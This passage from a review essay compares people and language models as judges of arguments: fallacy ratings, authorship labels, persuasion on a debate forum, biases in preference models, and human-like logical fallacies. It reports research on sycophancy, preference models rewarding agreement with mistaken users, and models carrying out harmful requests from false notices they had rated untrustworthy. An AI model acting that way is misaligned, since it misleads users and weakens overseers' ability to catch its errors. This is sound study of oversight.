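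| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.67 | 2.33 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.52 | 2.72 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.94 | 2.20 | 0.74 |

The gap between a reader's ratings of sound and fallacious comments is the best guide to how well that reader told good reasoning from bad. Claude gave fallacies the lowest ratings, but it also marked down the sound comments, so its low ratings don't make it the best at spotting fallacies.

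It's less clear whether people did better than the models. The averages in the table come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between individual comments and participants. Nahar and colleagues also give plain averages for the AI models, where the gaps are much wider, at 1.90 for Gemini, 1.35 for GPT-5.2 and 1.29 for Claude. They don't give plain averages for people, so we can't tell whether Gemini separated the two kinds of comment better than people did.

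In another test, the models had to reason step by step, identifying each comment's main claim and looking for flaws before rating it. For comments without a source label, this lowered all three models' ratings of both sound and fallacious comments and slightly narrowed the gap between them, so it did not help the models distinguish the two.

The human participants were probably more alert than people usually are when they read online comments, because they had just read a short introduction to logical fallacies and half of what they saw was fallacious. Their ratings therefore come closer to measuring how well people find flaws when looking for them.

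### Which fallacies each audience rated highly

People were most lenient towards hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while the models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. Nahar and colleagues don't publish an average rating for each type of fallacy, so a rank correlation between people and each model can't be calculated. They do list selected pairs of types whose ratings differed significantly, with the three models pooled. For each type, the table counts how many others it scored above or below in those lists.

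| Fallacy | People: scored above | People: scored below | Models: scored above | Models: scored below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty generalization | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| False dilemma | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Appeal to nature | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Appeal to tradition | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Appeal to worse problems | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Appeal to authority | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Appeal to the majority | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
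| Slippery slope | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Nahar and colleagues conclude that people and models may have complementary weaknesses, so each could catch errors the other misses. The best evidence for this is that people rated hasty generalizations as more logical than appeals to tradition, while the models did the reverse.

But the table also shows considerable agreement. People, like the models, rated appeals to nature above appeals to authority, appeals to the majority and slippery slopes. Six pairs of fallacies appear in both lists, and people and models ranked five of them the same way. This is limited evidence of a shared ranking, because the higher-ranked fallacy in all five pairs is an appeal to nature or tradition, and the lists leave out an unknown number of other pairs.

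The ranking also rests on very few texts. Each participant saw two examples of each fallacy, out of about six used in the whole experiment, so one or two unusually reasonable examples could have raised a fallacy's rank. In one appeal to tradition, for instance, the commenter argues that fear of snakes has saved many lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to the tradition. Saving lives is a good reason to keep a tradition, whatever its age, so a model that gives this comment a middling score isn't obviously wrong. A quarter of the articles were about environmental issues, where it often does matter whether something is natural, which may have helped the appeals to nature.

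Pooling the models could also hide differences between them. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the persuasion techniques that worked varied widely from judge to judge, so an average over three models may not describe any of them well.

People were relatively unsure of the high ratings they gave hasty generalizations, perhaps because they sensed a flaw they couldn't identify. The models, by contrast, were most confident about appeals to nature and tradition, the fallacies they rated highest. If this difference holds more generally, asking human overseers to flag the verdicts they are unsure about would catch some of their errors, but a model's stated confidence would be little help in finding its errors.

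### Who supposedly wrote the argument

The largest difference between people and models in the experiment involved labels saying who wrote the comments, not the type of fallacy. Nahar and colleagues told some participants that a human had written all the comments, and others that an AI had, or that one had assisted the other. In fact, people had written all of them with AI assistance. The models received the same labels. The table averages the three models' ratings.

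| Supposed author | People: sound | People: fallacious | Models: sound | Models: fallacious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 3.87 | 2.40 | 3.38 | 2.42 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 3.12 | 2.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 3.18 | 2.36 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 3.30 | 2.43 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 3.39 | 2.49 |

Believing that a human was the main author raised people's ratings of fallacious comments by almost a point but didn't change their ratings of sound ones. The gap between the two ratings shrank from 1.47 to 0.42, so participants became much worse at telling the two kinds of comment apart. Applying a stricter standard to all comments wouldn't correct this. Participants also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which fits the dual-process idea that a reassuring cue reduces scrutiny.

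Participants didn't seem to know which labels helped them. When Nahar and colleagues asked them to rank the possible sources, 348 of the 505 put human authors first and 461 put undisclosed authorship last. Yet people spotted fallacies most easily when the source was undisclosed.

Nahar and colleagues describe the models as largely stable across labels, because no difference between two labels was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, all three models rated both sound and fallacious comments higher under the "human" label than under the "AI" label, by 0.20 points on average. The shift was larger for sound comments than for fallacious ones, so it didn't make the models worse at telling them apart.

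This helps to explain an apparent conflict with *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that labels affect models. In that study, 40 people and eight models rated how much they trusted answers to health questions, some written by health professionals and some by GPT-4o. The researchers labelled the same answer as human-written for some readers and AI-generated for others. People's average trust was 3.80 out of 5 under the "human" label and 3.67 under the "AI" label. All eight models also rated answers as more trustworthy under the "human" label.

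The models in Nahar and colleagues' study shifted by 0.20 points, more than the 0.13 points for the people in this experiment. So models may have responded similarly in both studies, with Nahar and colleagues less able to detect the shift because they had fewer texts.

The results of the two experiments differ more for people. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, ratings of fallacious comments differed by 0.82 points between the "human" and "AI" labels, about six times the labels' effect on trust in health answers. One possible reason is that Nahar and colleagues' participants saw the same label throughout, while the participants who rated health answers saw both and could notice that the label varied. Labels may also affect judgments of logic and trust differently. I expect labels to have some effect in other settings, but not necessarily one as large as 0.82 points.

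Sun and colleagues also tracked where people looked. Participants looked longer at the answer when it was labeled "AI" and longer at the label when it said "human", which supports the idea that the "human" label makes people read less carefully. The researchers found a similar pattern in models' attention weights, which determine how much each part of the text contributes to the model's processing. But a meaningless placeholder label received even more attention than the "human" one, so a model's attention to a label is poor evidence that it trusts the label.

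Neither experiment shows that labels fool models into accepting wrong answers. The health answers had no planted errors, and a label can be useful evidence when some sources are more reliable than others. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues) also reports that cues about a text's source or the writer's expertise bias both people and models.

For human oversight, the most worrying case is probably an AI system's argument presented under a person's name. A manager might read a flawed analysis carefully if it came directly from a chatbot, but much less carefully if a colleague had pasted it into a report.

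### Arguments that changed someone's mind

The arguments people rate as most logical may not be the ones that change their minds. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared models with people on arguments that had or hadn't changed someone's mind on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their minds.

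The study paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, read each reply as if they were the original poster and decided whether it had changed their view. Their agreement with the real posters was slight, with Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Part of the problem may be that one person's change of mind is hard for anyone to predict. A poster might ignore a good reply because it arrived late or repeated an earlier one. To know whether the models differ from people, we would need to see how well other people predict the same deltas. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so they seem to share a standard of persuasiveness that the posters don't.

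Chen, Chen and Li then examined which features of a reply were associated with success. In the table, a number above 1 means that replies with more of the feature were more likely to succeed, and a number below 1 means that they were less likely to succeed.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 | 1.05 |
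| Vocabulary that wasn't in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

Long replies had the greatest advantage with both audiences. This makes length the best candidate for a shared weakness, although longer replies also tend to contain more reasons. The estimated effects of formatting on people and models are almost identical, although the one for people just missed statistical significance. The paper describes models as more responsive to formatting than people.

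People and models differed most clearly over vocabulary, with people more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new, while models favoured replies that reused the words of the original post. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had found a similar preference in older models. They asked each model questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, gave it two web passages with opposite answers, and recorded which passage its answer followed. They then edited the passages to see which changes made the models follow them more often.

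Adding the sentence "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, substantially raised a passage's success rate. Style changes meant to make a passage more credible, such as adding scientific references or using a more objective tone, had no effect on the rate or lowered it. Wan and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on how people judge websites, but they didn't show their own passages to people. The forum replies provide part of that comparison, and they suggest that repeating the question's words works on models but not on people.

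Forum replies with links did better with both people and models, which seems to conflict with Wan and colleagues' finding that references do little to persuade a model. However, people who include links may also write better arguments. Wan and colleagues added references to existing passages, so their result is better evidence of the effect of references alone.

The models also gave less weight than the original posters did to emotional appeals, and more to signs of credibility, such as professional expertise or personal experience. This agrees with the mathematics experiments, where appeals to pity tended to lower model judges' scores. But replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility were the most persuasive to both people and models, persuading people 57% of the time and models 66%.

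### Equal accuracy, different errors

A model that is as accurate as people may still make quite different mistakes. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used 833 political debates from a website where users voted on which side had argued more convincingly. GPT-4 picked the majority's choice 60.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for individual voters. Llama 2, an open model, picked it 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the three options (for, against or a tie).

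Rescala and colleagues reasonably describe GPT-4's performance as similar to a person's. Even with similar performance, a voter checking GPT-4's verdicts would catch anywhere from none of its errors, if the two fail on the same debates, to all of them, if they fail on completely different ones.

Majority opinion is also a weak standard for accuracy, because if most voters fell for a misleading speech, a model that fell for it too would count as accurate.

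The forum experiment shows that similar error rates can hide large differences in how models judge replies. All eight models disagreed with the original posters on 41% to 46% of replies. Because exactly half the replies had earned a delta, the published errors can be converted into the shares of replies with and without a delta that each model accepted, and then into discriminability (d').

| Model | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted | All errors | d' |
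|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 44% | 0.32 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 44% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 46% | 0.31 |

These three models were almost equally good at telling successful replies from unsuccessful ones, but none was very good at it. They differed greatly in how readily they answered that a reply had changed their mind. Gemini gave that answer for nearly three times as many of the unsuccessful replies as GLM did.

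This readiness depended partly on the instructions. When Chen, Chen and Li asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight models became harder to persuade. The result of a comparison between people and a model can therefore depend on the role the experimenter assigns to the model.

### Rating an argument and being misled by it

People's ratings of an argument can differ from its effect on them, as they did in Younis's experiment with straw men. Nahar and colleagues asked participants how logical each comment was but not whether they believed its conclusion, so a high rating doesn't show that a fallacy fooled anyone.

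Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing each web passage was on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings had little relation to which passages the models followed when answering questions.

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on information they say they don't trust. They wrote 196 false notices, such as messages asking for a payment or a password, and gave five models simulated tools for carrying out the requests. Each model first rated how credible the notice was, and then a user asked it to act. When models had rated a notice as untrustworthy, they still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

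Asking for a rating also changed how often the models took the harmful action, as the table shows.

| Model | Without rating the notice | After rating the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% |

Always asking for a rating would make four of these five models look safer than they are in ordinary use. Some of the harmful actions probably reflect obedience rather than belief, since the user had asked the model to act. When Kanaan and colleagues removed the direct request, the models took fewer harmful actions but also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

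A model's judgment of credibility may also be a poor guide to what people trust. In another part of the study, GPT-4o-mini screened thousands of model-written texts and accepted those it found credible and worth sharing. Human raters trusted the accepted texts only 0.29 points more than the rejected ones on a five-point scale. This comparison again measures trust, not whether people were misled, because a check of 150 accepted texts found none that were verifiably false.

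Being asked for a rating may make people harder to fool too. Nahar and colleagues' participants had to judge the logic of every comment before moving on to the next. An overseer who reads an AI system's report to decide what to do next may never check whether its reasoning is sound.

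## Preference data: which devices raters and preference models reward

Developers train preference models on records of people's choices between chatbot responses. These records contain far more human judgments than any of the experiments above. If people tend to choose flattering or long-winded responses, the records should show it. Comparing them with a preference model's choices can then suggest whether the model has learned the same tendency, exaggerated it or learned a different one.

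### What people's choices have in common

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. The study took 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic training dataset. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful, more polite and closer to the user's views. A regression then estimated how much each feature raised a response's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal.

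Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won a comparison, and an authoritative tone was an even better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so a response that agreed with the user would win at most about 56% of otherwise equal comparisons.

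The website Chatbot Arena also records preferences. Users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four style features to this calculation: length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. When they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

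Arena's *Sentiment Control* later also adjusted rankings for emojis and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This adjustment lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta had customized that version to optimize for human preference.

The ranking of devices varies between sites. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected 795 votes on ten models, lists and bold text influenced votes more than length did. These analyses also can't separate a device from the content that usually comes with it. Li and colleagues point out, for example, that longer answers may be better.

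### Changing one device at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate five devices: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add one device, then rewrite the result to remove it. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for instance, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis". They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because rewriting can change a text in unintended ways.

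Three people judged each of 100 pairs per device. Four preference models, all trained on the same preference data, and three general-purpose models also judged each pair. The table shows how often people and the preference models chose the version with the device.

| Device | People | Preference models |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Flattery | about 50% | about 50% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
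| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | much lower than the models | about 61% |

People and preference models favoured lists equally. People disliked padding, but the models favoured it. People also strongly preferred plain words to jargon, while the models had almost no preference. The three general-purpose judges stood out for choosing flattery roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

People's dislike of the longer versions seems to conflict with the votes on Chatbot Arena, which favor longer answers. This is probably because longer Arena answers usually contain more information, while GPT-4o was told here to lengthen the response and change nothing else. The paired rewrites suggest that content may also explain why long replies changed more minds in the forum study by Chen, Chen and Li, a result that had made length look like a weakness people and models share.

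People and preference models often liked different texts, even though their averages were similar. For flattery, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters on about 41% of pairs, compared with about 50% if their choices had been unrelated. For jargon, they disagreed on more than half the pairs. Given how often each side chose jargon, unrelated choices would have produced disagreement on about 49%, so the models' choices didn't predict which jargon-laden answers people liked.

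Part of this disagreement arises because the human raters disagreed with each other. The published agreement scores imply that all three raters chose the same response in only about 22% of the flattery pairs that had a clear majority. Three coin tosses would match 25% of the time, although the comparison is rough because raters could also call a tie. No model could agree closely with a majority this unstable. Raters agreed more often about jargon, where about 32% of the votes were unanimous.

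### How a weak cue becomes a strong one

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the preference models' training data. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response won 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time, even though people rejected jargon in four out of five of the paired rewrites.

An invented example shows how both results could be true. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response has jargon and the other is plain. Experts tend to use jargon, so the response with jargon is more accurate in 70 pairs, and people choose it in 50 of those. The plain response is more accurate in the other 30 pairs, and people choose the one with jargon in only 4. Jargon wins 54 of the 100 comparisons. Yet people dislike it, because they choose the more accurate response 87% of the time when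 it is plain (26 of 30) and 71% when it has jargon (50 of 70).

A preference model that could recognize accuracy would learn to reward accuracy and penalize jargon. One that can't will learn only that jargon usually wins. Preference models commonly give each response a score r and turn the difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

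To predict that jargon wins 54% of the time, the preference model has to add ln(54/46), or about 0.16, to the score of a response with jargon. This bonus reflects the data accurately, but using the scores to pick a winner exaggerates the preference. Between two otherwise equal responses, the one with jargon always scores higher, so it wins 100% of the time instead of 54%. A language model trained on these scores also gets a slightly higher score by adding jargon to any answer, right or wrong.

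The same effect complicates the comparison in the table. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a preference model as choosing a device whenever the model scored it higher, however small the difference. A model that perfectly reproduced a slight human preference could therefore choose the device almost every time. The general-purpose judges' strong preference for flattery could be a slight one magnified in this way. Magnification can't explain the padding results, because people and the preference models had opposite preferences.

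To test whether training data could remove these preferences, the researchers retrained the preference models on extra pairs in which the response with the device was always labeled as worse. The models then chose jargon about 22% of the time, close to the human rate, and the longer version about 45% of the time. Their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. This is good evidence that the training examples control how much a model relies on a device, although the original reliance could also have had other causes.

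A preference model can learn to favour the opposite of what raters choose in a small majority of comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices, the average extra reward for agreeing with a user equals the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of comparison, and agreement wins 60% of the time in nine of them but 2% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. Agreement then wins about 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are about +0.41 in each of the nine and −3.89 in the tenth, so their average is slightly negative and the preference model learns to favour correction.

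### Convincing wrong answers

Sharma and colleagues used cases with a known right answer, which none of the results so far involve. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as "sound can travel through a vacuum" and the belief that you should wait half an hour between eating and swimming. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The possible responses were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive text that agreed with the user.

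The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive wrong answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the wrong answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the wrong answer higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% may be because the bare correction had no explanation, since Cai and colleagues found that a plain explanation makes judges accept more answers, right or wrong. The wrong answers also had an advantage because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates under a related preference model, while the corrections were not selected this way.

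Five crowd-workers also compared each wrong answer with the explained correction. They mostly chose the correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues had defined difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, so people had more trouble with the claims that the model rated as more likely. This could mean that the same kinds of persuasive writing work on both. A simpler explanation is that people and models have learned the same popular myths, which would make them misjudge the same evidence.

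More recent preference models still sometimes reward agreement with mistaken users. Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. Public preference models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts and favoured correction on the rest.

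Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five preference models on questions that each model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers tried to remove this tendency by deleting the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. We would expect this if agreement is a useful cue, since users are often right and a preference model that ignored their suggestions would lose information.

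All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the right answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Even when both answers were wrong, the models favoured the one without the hedge. Authoritative responses won in Sharma and colleagues' data, which suggests that people may share this weakness, but nobody tested the hedged pairs on people.

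The preference for length has partly reversed in newer preference models, so padding can now count against an answer. Fein and colleagues tested whether preference models chose right answers to school mathematics problems over wrong ones, using a concise and a padded version of each right answer. An older model did no better than chance when the right answer was concise but chose it at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, did worse when the right answer was padded.

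Removing one cue may also make another more important. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), penalizing length during training produced a model that wrote shorter answers but was overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Whether human raters are the source

Preference data can't be the only reason models give in to users. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, while every version with further training did so, including some that had learned from example conversations but not yet from preferences.

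In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model chose between responses using written principles that discourage sycophancy. A preference model fitted to those choices still rewarded sycophantic responses. This is a reason to doubt Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that feedback from explicit rules or AI systems could avoid the biases of human raters.

### Preferred and misleading responses

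People's 90% preference for lists is weak evidence that a list would make them accept a wrong answer, since they may just find lists easier to read. Similarly, flattery attached to a correct answer needn't mislead anyone. Preferences also depend on what users ask for. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time on Chatbot Arena, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

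Preference models can also predict people's choices without using the content of the responses. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined a dataset of human preferences between descriptions of emotions. A rule that ignored the text and picked the description from whichever AI system usually won agreed with people on 66% of pairs. Models trained to read the descriptions did about as well, so their agreement with people is weak evidence that the same things influence both.

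The raters differ from human overseers too. Most of Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants were crowd-workers doing a three-to-four-minute task, though the instructions asked them to justify each choice in detail. The raters for vagueness were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about. Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers had no internet access, so an overseer with a search engine and several hours would probably reject more of the convincing wrong answers, though one with hundreds of reports to approve might reject fewer.

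Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, because they are more likely to hold any mistaken belief the prompt expresses. Sharma and colleagues had crowd-workers judge answers to someone else's misconception, so if the conjecture is right, their results understate how often people would choose an answer that confirms a false belief they hold.

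## Reasoning problems: do models make the same inference errors as people?

Logic problems allow a closer comparison of models and people than preference data do. Their correct answers don't depend on what anyone prefers, and psychologists have recorded for decades which problems people get wrong and what they answer instead. Researchers can therefore check whether a model gives a wrong answer and whether it is the same one people give.

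### An illusory inference

Suppose you know that a hand of cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. You also know that it contains an ace. What can you conclude?

Most people conclude that the hand contains a queen. This is an illusory inference, a conclusion that seems obvious but doesn't follow. The second hand in the table fits both premises and has no queen.

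| Hand | Ace and queen, or king and jack? | Ace? | Queen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace, queen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ace, king, jack | Yes | Yes | No |
| King, jack | Yes | No | No |

*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) uses the erotetic (question-based) theory of reasoning to explain the mistake as a shortcut. On this theory, people treat the first premise as a question: is this an ace-and-queen hand or a king-and-jack hand? They then treat "there is an ace" as the answer. Because it matches the first option, they drop the second and conclude that there is a queen.

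Asking a further question prevents the mistake. Someone who wonders whether a king-and-jack hand could also hold an ace has three options: ace and queen; king, jack and ace; or king and jack without an ace. Learning that there is an ace rules out only the last, so the hand might not include a queen. The theory says that a conclusion is in "erotetic equilibrium" if a person could reach it whatever further questions they asked, and that such conclusions are always valid.

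The shortcut often gives the right answer. For example, people conclude there is a king from "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace", and asking further questions would not change that conclusion. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica therefore expected language models to pick up human fallacies even from text that mostly contains good reasoning, because the same process produces both the fallacies and the good reasoning.

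The theory also predicts that people will make the mistake less often if they hear about the ace first, since they can't treat it as the answer to a question that hasn't come up yet. Experiments have confirmed this prediction.

A rival theory holds that people reason by imagining the situations the premises describe, and it predicts the same mistake. *Reasoning about possibilities* applies it to a puzzle in which either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching TV, or Mark is at the window looking into the garden. Most participants agreed that Jane is watching TV after learning that she is kneeling by the fire. GPT-4 drew the same conclusion, but this doesn't show which theory is right.

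### More correct answers and more human-like errors

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in early 2023 on 61 problems in logic, probability and decision-making. Many were variants of classic puzzles, such as the Linda problem, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They counted a wrong answer as a human-like fallacy if the erotetic theory predicted it.

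| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Human-like fallacies | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Share of wrong answers that were human-like fallacies | 41% | 63% | 95% |

GPT-4 gave more correct answers than GPT-3 but also produced nearly twice as many human-like fallacies. Both could increase because GPT-4 made almost no errors of any other kind.

This is limited evidence of a trend, because it comes from only three models, all from one company, and each model answered each problem once. The marking also favoured GPT-3, because a response counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, even if the model went on to justify it with nonsense.

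### New problems generated from the theory

Classic puzzles may appear in a model's training data, so Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) generated 383 new problems for *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. They used a program that implements the erotetic theory. The program altered and combined simple premises until the theory predicted a fallacious conclusion. They then turned the resulting formulas into stories on 12 themes.

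In one story, an alchemist has found that either cosmic dust transmutes things and vital mercury bends time, or cosmic dust grants immortality and vital mercury affects spirits. The alchemist also knows that cosmic dust grants immortality. The tempting but invalid conclusion is that vital mercury affects spirits. The models had to say what, if anything, followed, and a logic program checked their answers.

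Richardson and colleagues tested 38 models, none newer than spring 2025. They distinguished how often a model was wrong from what share of its errors were human-like. If one model makes 60 errors and another makes 30, and 12 of each model's errors are human-like, the share is 20% for the first and 40% for the second. The second model's share is higher only because it makes fewer errors of other kinds.

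On average, the models gave logically correct answers to 40.6% of the problems, and a model's accuracy didn't correlate with its Chatbot Arena score. But for models with higher scores, a larger share of their errors were human-like (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.03). The overall rate of human-like fallacies didn't rise significantly with the score.

The correlation is modest, and Arena votes are an odd measure of reasoning ability. However, Richardson and colleagues found a somewhat stronger correlation, 0.49, with estimated training compute for 19 of the models.

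A more serious limitation is that Richardson and colleagues didn't give the new problems to people, so "human-like" means only that the theory predicts people will make the error. Such predictions can fail. For example, *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions* reports that people didn't consistently make a mistake the rival theory predicted for sentences with "if and only if".

Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced the number of fallacies for 27 of the 38 models, as it does for people. GPT-4.5 committed 68% fewer. This makes it more likely that the models were using something like the shortcut, rather than reaching the same conclusions by coincidence.

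### Syllogisms that mislead both

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term, such as "all bakers are artists" and "some bakers are chemists". Of the 64 possible pairs of premises, 27 support a conclusion about the other two terms. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of 139 people with those of four sizes of Google's PaLM 2.

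One syllogism that misled both people and models had the premises "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists". Most people concluded that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The right conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, since the bakers are chemists and not artists. Only 3% of people's answers were correct, and the PaLM 2 models also did very badly.

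People usually give a variety of wrong answers to a syllogism they find hard, but in a few cases, including this one, they tend to give the same wrong answer. The three clearest cases for people also stood out for the PaLM 2 models. Across the 27 syllogisms, larger models were more like people in which problems led them to make this kind of confident error.

Larger models were also generally more accurate, although the largest did slightly worse than the second largest. People were right about half the time on the 27 syllogisms, while the best model was right about 75% of the time. The larger models solved some syllogisms that people find hard, such as "some bakers are artists" and "no bakers are chemists", which imply that some artists are not chemists. But every syllogism that PaLM 2 did poorly on was also hard for people, so people would have had trouble catching its errors.

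The same didn't hold for Llama 2. Its overall accuracy was similar to people's, but it struggled with some syllogisms that people find easy.

When no conclusion follows, people sometimes say so, but the PaLM 2 models almost never did. This was partly because of the wording of the instructions, since the models could give that answer when prompted in another format. They had also been trained only to predict text, not to answer questions well. *Position* (2025) argues that any conclusion from such a model, valid or invalid, is a by-product of predicting likely text. If so, the similarities with people's reasoning show which errors models can pick up from human writing, but not which ones remain after the further training that chatbots and model judges receive.

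### Belief bias

Eisape and colleagues avoided premises with any obvious connection to the real world. When a conclusion is about something familiar, people tend to accept invalid arguments for conclusions they believe and reject valid arguments for ones they don't. This is called belief bias. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* illustrates it with two arguments that, in slightly simpler words, are:

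- Nothing addictive is cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things aren't cigarettes.
- No cigarettes are cheap, and some addictive things are cheap, so some cigarettes aren't addictive.

People often accept an invalid syllogism if its conclusion is believable, but usually reject one with the same form if its conclusion is unbelievable. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a classic experiment in which people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

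A believable conclusion might make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or it might just make them more willing to accept an argument, valid or not. A 2010 analysis using signal detection theory suggested that the first effect, which psychologists had accepted for decades, may come from unsuitable statistical methods. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) followed up on that analysis.

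Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, asked 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 syllogisms followed from their premises. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and believability agreed minus its accuracy when they conflicted. The bias averaged 10.8 percentage points across the models, but it was below 2 points for each of the four most accurate ones.

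This measure also depends on how readily a model rejects arguments. Half the syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted the conclusions of these syllogisms as unbelievable. As a result, most of the problems where logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, and most of those where they "conflicted" were valid. A model that rejected every argument would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points.

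The last column of the table gives a correction calculated from the published figures. It shows the score each model would get if it accepted the same shares of valid and invalid arguments but ignored believability.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Published bias | Bias expected from strictness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | +46.9 | +43 |
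| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 0.3% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87% | 9% | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | +0.9 | +0.5 |
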